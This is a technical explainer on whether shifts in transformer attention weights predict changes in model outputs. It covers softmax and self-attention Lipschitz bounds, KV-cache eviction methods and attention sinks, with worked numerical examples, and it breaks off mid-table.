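# Whether attention redistribution predicts output change in transformer models

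## Attention weights, outputs and three meanings of "predict"

A transformer is a kind of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they look like shares of a fixed total, such as 60% for one word and 5% for another.

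Researchers display attention weights as a heatmap over the input to explain which tokens mattered. Engineers shift the weights to make a model follow instructions more closely, and some memory-saving software deletes tokens that receive little attention. All these uses assume that when attention weights change, the output changes in some corresponding way. Whether that is true depends on what "corresponding" means and on the computation between the weights and the output.

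### From tokens to probabilities

Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. An attention head, the unit that does the averaging, multiplies xᵢ by three learned matrices to produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The query at position i and the key at position j determine how much i draws on j. Their dot product, scaled down, is a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

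aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

For three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. In models that write text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d because they suspected that dot products of long vectors grow large and push softmax into regions where its output barely changes. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the first position has almost all the weight, and it still does after a moderate change in the scores.

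The head output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model, each with value vectors of 64 numbers), and another learned matrix maps their outputs back to the full width of the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to running each head independently and adding the results. The paper also stressed that where a head attends is completely separable from what information it moves. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while the value and output matrices determine what a position contributes at a given weight.

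A token's contribution to an attention head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) warns that looking only at the weights ignores the size of the vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

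The heads add their results to the residual stream, the running vector at each position. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function in between, and also adds its result to the stream. Normalisation keeps the numbers in range. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a common newer variant, leaves out the subtraction. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each block, but current models normalise before it.

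After the last layer, the output layer normalises the final residual vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax again to turn the logits into probabilities. Because every block adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original token. A change in one head therefore affects the logits directly, through its own term, and indirectly, by altering the stream that later layers work from and so changing their terms.

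"Output change" can mean a change in the logits, in the probabilities, or in the token the model outputs. If the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, that token stays the same until the logits change enough to close the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. An experiment that records only the output token can therefore find no effect even when the probabilities clearly change.

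### Three claims under one word

The claim that attention redistribution predicts output change may refer to an upper bound, where output change ≤ C × redistribution in every case, for some constant C. A small redistribution then guarantees a small output change. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) proves such a bound for the output of attention. The bound is sharp, meaning that some cases reach it, but the paper is theoretical and does not show how typical those cases are.

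Memory-saving methods need something like this bound. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all past tokens in the KV cache, which grows with every token. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV use accumulated attention scores to decide which tokens to keep, and discard the rest. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) points out that these methods implicitly assume that attention mass tracks causal importance. If a discarded token held 2% of a head's weight, that 2% moves to other tokens, and the methods assume that such a small shift will have little effect on the output. Whether a bound supports this assumption depends on C. With C = 50, a 2% shift could move 100% of the output probability, so the bound rules nothing out.

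Treating a heatmap as an explanation requires the opposite guarantee, a lower bound: output change ≥ c × redistribution, with c above zero. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. But if a heatmap of a negative film review shades "waste" darkest, a reader who concludes that this word caused the model's verdict is also assuming that the verdict would have been different had the attention gone elsewhere. Jain and Wallace (2019) made this assumption explicit in *Attention is not Explanation*, arguing that if attention explains predictions, alternative weights ought to yield corresponding changes in prediction. Their tests, on recurrent networks rather than transformers, set off a long dispute.

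Attention steering, which tries to increase the influence of a chosen part of the prompt, also relies on the lower bound. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two earlier methods. PASTA reduces the attention weight on everything except the instruction in selected heads, while SpotLight biases all heads until the instruction receives at least a target share of attention. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) edit the keys of the marked tokens before the attention scores are computed, so they don't need to store the full matrix of attention weights. Steering requires more than a lower bound because the output has to change in the desired direction.

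The formula for the head output shows why no lower bound can hold in general. If two positions have identical value vectors, all the weight on one can move to the other without changing the head output. How often trained models come close to this situation is an open question. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which tests a way of feeding graph structure into attention, treats changed attention as necessary but not sufficient evidence of changed text, and pairs each attention measurement with a controlled comparison of outputs.

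The weakest claim is statistical, that larger redistributions tend to go with larger output changes. It allows exceptions, so it can be true even when the lower bound is false. An upper bound does not establish it, because output changes can follow any pattern below that bound. The
correlation also depends on the set of cases, so one found across random shuffles of the attention weights may not hold for deleted words or rewritten prompts.

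Jain and Wallace also tested a version of the claim that compares importance with the weights themselves, rather than with changes in them. One of their measures of importance is leave-one-out, which removes a word and records how far the output moves. If a head loses a position that held weight p, and the remaining weights scale up to sum to one again, the share of weight that moves is exactly p. Testing whether high-weight words matter more is therefore close to testing whether bigger redistributions change the output more.

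### Altered by hand, or moved by the input

An experimenter can change the attention weights. Jain and Wallace computed their network's internal states once for each input, shuffled the attention weights 100 times and recomputed the prediction each time from the same states. Dangal and Shakya instead added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax. Adding a constant b to a score is equivalent to multiplying that position's weight by exp(b) and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this identity to show that two popular forms of steering are the same operation.

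In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 2 to the last score changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. About a third of the weight has moved. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each value vector be a single number:

| Values at the three positions | Head output before | Head output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

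The redistribution is identical in all three rows. The same dependence limits steering in practice. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* traces each position's contribution to both its attention weight and its value side, so a method that adjusts only the weights controls only one of the two factors.

"With all else fixed" is strictly true only at the head the experimenter modifies. Once that head's output changes, later layers compute new queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream. Dangal and Shakya applied their bias in every layer at once, so the value vectors also changed from the second layer on. A recurrent classifier with a single attention layer, like those of Jain and Wallace, does not have this complication.

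Weights also change because the input changes. Replace one word and the vector at that position is different, which gives it a new key and a new value vector. Let primes mark the quantities after the change. The change in the head output then splits into two sums:

o′ᵢ − oᵢ = Σⱼ a′ᵢⱼ (v′ⱼ − vⱼ) + Σⱼ (a′ᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼ) vⱼ

One sum contains the changes in the value vectors, and the other contains the changes in the attention weights. This split is a standard step in proofs. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) bounds each sum separately, and *LAWS* (2026), which proposes a cache for neural network computations, separates the same two effects.

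The upper bound can fail when the input changes, because a new word can attract exactly the same weight as the old one and still contribute a different value vector. The redistribution is then zero but the output change is not, so no constant C makes the inequality hold. An upper bound for this case must also include the change in the value vectors.

Some experiments edit attention weights to imitate a change of input. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much one step of a model's written reasoning affects what follows by setting the attention weights on that step to zero and rescaling the others. Removing the step from the input would also change the keys and values of later steps. The method ignores those effects as second-order, an assumption that could fail where later steps restate or build on the missing one. Deleting tokens from a KV cache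 is more like editing the weights than removing text from the input, because the remaining tokens keep the keys and values computed while the deleted tokens were present.

### Measuring the two changes

Upper bounds usually take the form of a Lipschitz constant. For a function f, this is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The function f(x) = 3x has a Lipschitz constant L of 3, so moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes L as the worst-case gain, the most that a function can amplify a disturbance. L sets no minimum on that amplification. Some functions, such as x², have no finite L over the whole line because their slope grows without limit, but between 0.9 and 1.1 a value of 2.2 suffices for x². A limit that holds only near a given input is a local Lipschitz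 constant. The distinction matters here because, as Brau and colleagues note, every feed-forward network built from standard layers is Lipschitz, with attention layers as the exception.

Attention weights and next-token probabilities are both probability distributions, so the same measures serve for both. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

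Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon*, Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how much probability has moved. At a distance of 0.1, no set of outcomes has gained or lost more than 0.1 in total probability. The "third of the weight" in the example above is a total variation distance of 0.33. Some proofs, including the one in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, use the sum without halving it, so their constants differ by a factor of two from those in proofs that halve it.

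KL divergence weighs ratios instead of differences:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is not symmetric. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37, using natural logarithms. KL(p‖q) is infinite if q is zero anywhere that p is not, as happens when an experimenter compares the original attention weights (p) with a version in which some are set to zero (q).

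Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this. It takes the midpoint m of the two distributions and averages KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m). The result is symmetric and never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. For the same pair, it is about 0.10. Jain and Wallace used it to measure the distance between two sets of attention weights, and used total variation for the distance between two predictions. A value of 0.69 on their attention scale and a value of 1 on their output scale both mean that the two distributions do not overlap.

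Statistical claims require a correlation, and studies of attention often use rank correlations, which compare orderings and ignore magnitudes. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the ranks. Both run from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If attention ranks three words 1, 2, 3 and leave-one-out ranks them 1, 3, 2, then τ is 0.33 and ρ is 0.5. Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, so in a long text the order among hundreds of words that hardly matter can affect it more than the order of the few that do. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this shortcoming.

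## From attention weights to the output of a head

Take one head and one query position, and drop the query's index, so that aⱼ is the weight on position j and o is the head output. If an experimenter replaces the weights aⱼ with a′ⱼ and leaves every value vector alone, only the second sum in the earlier split of the head-output change remains:

o′ − o = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) vⱼ

The equation is exact, and it is linear, so twice the redistribution in the same pattern gives twice the change.

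### Two upper bounds

The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality). If V is the length of the longest value vector, then

‖o′ − o‖ ≤ V · Σⱼ |a′ⱼ − aⱼ|

Call this the norm bound. It counts every gain and every loss of weight as a separate disturbance. But the weights sum to one both before and after, so gains and losses must balance, and a tighter bound follows from that. Let T be the total variation distance between the old and new weights. The positions that gained weight gained T in all, and the positions that lost weight lost T in all. Therefore

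o′ − o = T · (g − l)

where g is the average value vector of the gainers, each counted in proportion to its gain, and l is the corresponding average for the losers. Two such averages can't lie further apart than the two most distant value vectors. If D is that largest distance, then

‖o′ − o‖ ≤ T · D

We call this the distance bound. It is at least as strong as the norm bound, because the summed absolute change is 2T and D is at most 2V. D is also the smallest constant that works, since shifting weight between the two most distant positions changes the output by exactly T · D.

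In a small example, three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4), and the head gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its output is (0.8, 0.8). Moving 0.3 of weight from token 1 to token 2 does not change the output, because the two tokens have the same value vector. Moving the same 0.3 from token 1 to token 3 changes the output by 0.3 × (−1, 4) = (−0.3, 1.2), a vector of length 0.3 × √17, or about 1.24. The distance bound gives the same number, since T is 0.3 and D is √17. The norm bound gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, almost twice the true change.

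The gap between the bounds can be much wider. Adding (0, 100) to all three value vectors leaves the true change at 1.24, because a component shared by every value vector contributes the same amount however the head distributes its attention weight. The distance bound also stays at 1.24, but the norm bound rises to 62.4.

Both bounds also apply to what the head adds to the residual stream if we multiply each value vector by the head's output matrix before measuring lengths and distances. Either way, D and V depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a bound computed for one text may not hold for another.

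### Different weights, same output

Identical value vectors, like those of tokens 1 and 2, already rule out a general lower bound on output change, but they are a coincidence. With enough tokens, attention can shift without changing the output even without such a coincidence. Suppose four tokens have the value vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Weights of 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49 give a head output of (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.01. The total variation distance between the two sets of weights is 0.96, close to its maximum of 1.

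A set of weight changes leaves the head's output unchanged if the changes sum to zero and the value vectors multiplied by those changes also sum to zero. For n tokens and value vectors with d entries, these conditions give d + 1 equations in n unknowns, so at least n − d − 1 independent directions of redistribution have no effect whenever n is greater than d + 1. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that attention weights are not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them uniquely. Softmax weights are all strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives valid weights. The rest of the model then receives the same vector, so its final output is also unchanged.

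Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has value vectors of 128 entries. At the end of a prompt of 131,072 tokens, a head's attention can therefore be redistributed in at least 130,943 independent directions without changing its output.

The theorem guarantees that attention weights can change in some directions without affecting the head's output, but it doesn't establish how much weight a trained head could move this way. A change must stop when some weight reaches zero, and Brunner and colleagues note that a weight already close to zero can severely limit it. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the redistributions that leave the output unchanged may all be tiny.

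Brunner and colleagues offered some evidence on this from BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole passage at once. They split each set of attention weights into a component that the value vectors cancel and a remainder, which they called effective attention. Effective attention can have negative entries, so its entries are not shares. Raw and effective attention were identical on Wikipedia passages shorter than 64 tokens, the number of dimensions in BERT's value vectors. In longer passages, the correlation between them fell as length grew. BERT's middle layers give heavy attention to the separator token, which marks the boundary between segments of text, but this pattern disappeared almost completely from effective attention.

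In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that the proof does not account for how a head produces its weights. A head computes its scores from queries and keys. If the keys have 64 entries, the table of scores for all queries has rank at most 64, which restricts the patterns it can contain. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review. All of these sets required a score table of higher rank than the head could produce. They did not show that a head can never produce such alternatives, and they still regard the weights of ordinary transformers as prone to being non-unique.

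The objection matters when attention weights shift because a query has changed, but not when an experimenter overwrites them, since the experimenter can choose any pattern. A query in these models has 64 adjustable numbers and the head output has 64 entries, so counting equations no longer shows that some weight changes must leave the output the same.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that value vectors are more redundant than their size implies. In a model variant with 512-entry value vectors, the vectors should have stayed independent up to 512 tokens, but they became dependent at around 380. The researchers attribute this to words that occur together having similar meanings.

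### Deleting a token

KV-cache eviction always scales up the remaining weights in proportion, and because the pattern is so restricted, its effect has a simple formula. Let the deleted token j hold weight p. The other tokens contribute o − p vⱼ, and dividing by 1 − p makes their weights sum to one again. Subtracting the old output gives

change in head output = (o − p vⱼ) / (1 − p) − o = p / (1 − p) · (o − vⱼ)

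Deleting token j changes the head's output by p times the difference between the new output and the deleted value vector vⱼ. Here p is the token's attention weight, which is also the amount of weight redistributed, and the new output is the weighted average of the remaining value vectors. A token with a large weight can therefore be deleted with little effect on the head's output if that average is close to vⱼ.

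Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, score tokens for eviction with this formula, after passing the change through the head's output matrix. They trace the underlying identity to CAOTE, a method from 2025. For a set of deleted tokens J with total weight P, Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the corresponding expression:

change in head output = Σ aⱼ (o − vⱼ) / (1 − P), summing over the tokens in J

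Applied to the three-token example, with its weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formulas give the following.

| Deleted | Weight that moves | Change in head output | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | (−0.20, 0.80) | 0.82 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | (−0.09, 0.34) | 0.35 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | (0.20, −0.80) | 0.82 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.8 | (−0.80, 3.20) | 3.30 |
| Tokens 1 and 3 | 0.7 | (0.20, −0.80) | 0.82 |

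Token 3 has the smallest weight, but deleting it changes the output as much as deleting token 1. An eviction method that uses only attention weight would remove token 3 first, even though removing token 2 would change the output less. Deleting tokens 1 and 2 together changes the output far more than the sum of their separate effects, because each compensates for the loss of the other. Tokens 1 and 3 move the output in opposite directions, and deleting both is no worse than deleting either one alone.

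Because effects combine like this, finding the best set of k tokens to delete is NP-hard, as Zhang and colleagues prove, so no efficient exact method exists unless P equals NP. The problem is NP-hard even when the value vectors have a single entry and the weights are equal. Choosing the tokens then amounts to splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups of equal size and equal sum, which was already known to be NP-hard.

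### Minimising a bound instead

Feng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CriticalKV*, avoid the exact problem by working with an upper bound. Write wⱼ for the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, and measure length by adding up the absolute values of the entries, marked ‖·‖₁. Let S be the total weight of the tokens that stay. Their bound, rearranged, is

‖change‖₁ ≤ Σ aⱼ‖wⱼ‖₁ over deleted tokens + (1/S − 1) · Σ aⱼ‖wⱼ‖₁ over kept tokens

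Deleted tokens lose all their weight, and the weight of each kept token grows by a factor of 1/S. The inequality multiplies each token's gain or loss by the length of that token's projected value vector, then adds up the results. It is therefore a version of the norm bound that uses each token's own vector length instead of the largest length for every token.

If S is above one half, the factor 1/S − 1 is below one. A token then adds less to the bound if it is kept than if it is dropped, and the difference is greatest for tokens with a large product of weight and length. CriticalKV scores tokens by this product. To get S above one half, it first uses part of the memory budget to keep the tokens with the largest weights. With half the budget used this way, Feng and colleagues found that S exceeded one half in more than 99% of attention heads.

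This bound has the same weakness as the norm bound. If the output matrix in the three-token example is the identity, deleting token 1 gives a bound of 1.6, while the true change, measured in the same way, is 1.0. The bound counts both the weight that token 1 loses and the weight that token 2 gains, even though the two tokens have the same value vector. Lowering the bound still helped in practice. Compared with selection by attention weight alone, CriticalKV reduced the change in output in over 92% of Llama's heads.

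### When separate effects add up

DropKV computes the exact effect of deleting each token on its own and evicts the tokens with the smallest effects. This shortcut ignores interactions. Doing so would be a serious mistake in the three-token example, but Zhang and colleagues identify a condition under which it is not.

The vector from token j's value to the head output is rⱼ = o − vⱼ. The cone condition requires that there be a unit vector u and a constant c > 0 such that the component of every rⱼ along u is at least c times the length of rⱼ. The effects of different deletions then cannot cancel, because their components along u all have the same sign.

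The guarantee follows from two inequalities. The triangle inequality shows that the joint effect is not much larger than the sum of the separate effects, as long as the deleted weights are small. The cone condition shows that it is not much smaller than c times that sum. DropKV picks the tokens whose separate effects have the smallest sum, so its joint effect cannot exceed the best possible one by more than a factor of

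1 / (c (1 − ε)(1 − kε))

where ε is the largest weight among the candidates for deletion and k is the number deleted.

The condition can't hold for all tokens at once. The head output is the weighted average of the value vectors, so the weighted sum of the vectors rⱼ over the whole prompt is zero, and some must point against the others. Zhang and colleagues impose the condition only on a pool of tokens with low attention. They tested it with 128,000-token prompts, on tens of thousands of combinations of layer, head and query position in each of three models.

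| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-512K | Qwen2.5-7B-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone condition holds | 91.2% | 91.1% | 76.5% |
| Median c | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.074 |
| Guarantee applies (small weights too) | 89.1% | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| Median factor in the guarantee, where it applies | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.3 |

The result is weaker than these percentages suggest. A c of 0.107 allows a vector to be up to 84 degrees from u, so "leaning the same way" often means only that no vector points backwards. The condition also usually fails in the earliest layers, holding in about 16% of cases in Llama's first layer and under 10% in Qwen's first four. And a guarantee of staying within ten times the optimum offers little assurance when deleting most of a cache.

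DropKV performed far better than the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of 20 tokens from shorter prompts, tried every selection, and compared DropKV's choice with the best one. In every group of cases, the median change in head output was at most 1.16 times the optimum, and the worst single case was 1.82 times the optimum.

The cone condition also gives a lower bound on the change in head output, although no such bound holds in general. If the deleted tokens satisfy the condition and each of their value vectors is at least a distance r from the head output, then the head output changes by at least c · r · P, where P is the deleted weight and equals the amount of redistribution. So when redistribution comes from deleting tokens, a larger shift of weight raises the minimum change in most of the cases measured. With c around 0.1, this minimum is low, and it applies only to the head output.

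### Weight multiplied by length

Correcting attention weights for the size of the value vectors is an older idea than cache eviction. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing the weight aⱼ with the length of the vector that token j contributes, which is aⱼ times the token's value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. The paper applied this measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences.

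For most tokens the correction was modest. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, and across ordinary words they had almost no relation to the weights (a rank correlation of −0.06). The tokens with the most attention were exceptions. For the separator token the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight also tended to give it a shorter vector, and the two largely cancelled. The correlation was weaker for commas and periods (−0.25). Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements explain how BERT could attend heavily to separators even though changing those weights hardly affected its predictions, as earlier researchers had found.

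They also found that BERT gives shorter vectors to common words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight, so a heatmap of the weights does not show that common words are discounted.

Length is still an incomplete correction because it ignores direction, as Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) argued in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They replaced length with a measure of how close each token's contribution is to the output of the whole attention block. When they deleted the tokens this measure ranked highest, BERT's confidence in its prediction fell further than when they deleted the tokens that length-based scores ranked highest.

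Even a perfect measure of a token's contribution to the head output would not measure the effect of redistributing its attention weight. Suppose ten tokens have the same value vector and a weight of 0.1 each. Each contributes a tenth of the head output, but deleting one and redistributing its weight to the others leaves the output unchanged. The deletion formula correctly gives zero here because it uses the value vector's distance from the head output, whereas CriticalKV and Kobayashi and colleagues use the distance from zero.

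When Zhang and colleagues picked tokens at random, or from those with the least attention, choosing which to delete by attention weight alone did almost as well as DropKV, with median results within 0.02 of each other. The gap was larger for tokens that the two methods ranked very differently. With half of the 20 tokens deleted, DropKV's median was 1.03 times the optimum and selection by weight gave 1.09 to 1.15. Attention weight is therefore a fair guide to how deleting ordinary tokens affects the head output, but it fails for tokens with unusual value vectors.

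### Attention sinks

The most common tokens of that kind are attention sinks, which, regardless of their content, receive a large share of attention from many positions. In language models the sink is often the first token. The usual explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add to the residual stream. Putting the weight on a token with a value vector close to zero keeps the head's output small, so the residual stream changes little. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, reports that researchers have confirmed small value vectors for sinks in BERT, in vision transformers and in the LLaMA and OLMo language models. It is still unclear why training shrinks these vectors.

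*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that a head can keep its output small by putting most of its attention weight on a token with a small value vector. The length of the head output is at most the weighted average of the lengths of the value vectors. If 95% of the weight is on a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest is on value vectors of length 2, the output has length at most about 0.2.

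A converse holds too. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, consider a head that puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a sink and has an output no longer than δ. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large contribution from the sink, so the sink's value vector can be no longer than

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 2, the limit is 0.21. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves a companion result, that a near-zero output requires a large weight on the token with the small value. The result assumes that all the other value vectors have a substantial component in one common direction, which is much like the cone condition. Without this assumption, those vectors could cancel, and the output could be near zero without a sink.

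Sinks are the clearest case of large weights that contribute little, but deleting a sink can still change the head output a lot. With vⱼ = 0, the deletion formula gives a change in head output of p / (1 − p) · o. For a sink with 90% of the weight, that is nine times the original output, because deletion redistributes the sink's weight and every other token's share grows tenfold. This is why Go and Park's scoring usually keeps the sink without a special rule. A sink that stays in the cache also limits the effect of other evictions, since deleting other tokens can move at most 10% of the weight if the sink holds 90%.

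Fesser and colleagues tested this distinction in vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. When a sink had a small value vector, setting that vector to zero barely changed the final-layer representations. Removing attention to the sink was disruptive, and so was replacing its value vector with that of an ordinary token. The attention weight on such a sink matters because it would otherwise go to other tokens.

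Not all sinks have short value vectors. In DINOv2-G, a large vision model, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. Those in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. In deeper layers, many had vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same vector to every position that attended to them, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Both kinds appear as a bright vertical stripe on a heatmap, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did change the final representations. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, where a sink with a long value vector can dominate the head output at many positions.

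A token with a short value vector may still affect a model's output substantially. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied π0.5, a robot-control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its beginning-of-sequence token had the profile of a classic sink, with high attention and a short value vector. Setting that vector to zero, while leaving the attention weights at that step unchanged, raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another, although removing such a short vector would be expected to make almost no difference. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points, so its size is uncertain. π0.5 passes through 18 layers ten times to make each movement, and the contributions of a short vector with a large weight can add up over those passes.

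## When the input changes: Lipschitz bounds for softmax and self-attention

The distance bound assumes the value vectors stay the same. A new input changes the queries, keys and values together, so a bound for this case has to start from the size of the input change and account for its effect on the scores, weights and values.

### How quickly softmax responds

Take one query again, with score sⱼ and weight aⱼ for position j. If the scores change by small amounts dsⱼ, softmax changes the weights by

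daⱼ = aⱼ · (dsⱼ − Σₖ aₖ dsₖ)

The sum is the average score change, weighted by attention. A position gains weight when its score rises by more than this average, and the gain is proportional to the weight it already has.

The same information fits in a square matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which weight i changes with score j. It equals aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) when i = j, and −aᵢaⱼ otherwise. The local Lipschitz constant of softmax is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a small vector of score changes. The global constant is the smallest number that no local constant exceeds.

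Many papers have assumed that softmax's global Lipschitz constant is 1, and Xu and colleagues reported 1/4 in 2022. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the constant is 1/2 in every p-norm. The p-norms are different ways to measure a vector's size. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm is ordinary length, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value.

The proof is short. For p = ∞, a matrix's stretch factor is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For row i of the softmax Jacobian, that sum is

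aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + Σ aᵢaⱼ (over all j ≠ i) = 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

because the other weights add up to 1 − aᵢ. The result is never more than 1/2, which it reaches at aᵢ = 1/2. For p = 1 the stretch factor is the largest column sum, and the Jacobian is symmetric, so the limit is again 1/2. For any p in between, a standard inequality says that the stretch factor is at most

(factor for p = 1)^(1/p) · (factor for p = ∞)^(1 − 1/p)

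and if both factors are at most 1/2, so is this product.

The constant 1/2 cannot be made smaller. Nair showed that for p = 1 and p = ∞, softmax attains 1/2 whenever one position has exactly half the weight. For other values of p and more than two positions, it only approaches 1/2, as the weights on two positions each approach half. Nair also perturbed the attention scores of two language models on 100 prompts. The largest ratio of weight change to score change was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. These are maxima over many heads and tokens, so they show that trained models can come very close to 1/2, but they do not describe a typical head.

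With two positions, the local constant is exactly 2a(1 − a), where a is either weight. The last column of the table shows how much weight moves when one score rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1.

| Weights | Local Lipschitz constant | Weight that moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small score changes barely alter the attention weights, but large ones can. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, their scores differ by about 4.6, and an input that makes the scores equal moves 0.49 of the weight.

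A similar calculation limits the total variation distance. If the weights of a group of positions add up to w, softmax changes w at a rate of w(1 − w) times the difference between the average score change inside the group and outside it. Since w(1 − w) is at most 1/4,

TV(a, a′) ≤ r / 4

where r is the gap between the largest and the smallest score change. By the distance bound, if the scores change and the value vectors do not, the head output moves by at most r · D / 4. The number of tokens does not enter.

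When attention is evenly spread, changing the scores has little effect on the weights as measured by ordinary length, but not necessarily as measured by total variation. With 1,000 positions sharing the weight equally, the local constant for ordinary length is 0.001. If half the scores then rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, each weight changes by only about 0.0001, but 0.05 of the weight moves in total, as much as in the first row of the table.

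### Why self-attention has no global constant

Softmax has a small Lipschitz constant, but the scores that feed it are products of queries and keys, and a new input can change both. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, even when the queries and keys include bias terms.

The idea of the proof is visible when each token is a single number, the score between tokens i and j is xᵢxⱼ, and the value of token j is xⱼ itself. Set the query token to zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends equally to every token and the output is their mean. As the query token moves away from zero, the output at its position changes at a rate of

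variance of the tokens + 1/n

where n is the number of tokens. The other tokens can lie as far apart as we like, so the variance has no upper limit, and neither does the rate. The table shows three cases in which the first token moves from 0 to 0.01.

| Tokens | Weight that moves | Output change | Output change ÷ input change |
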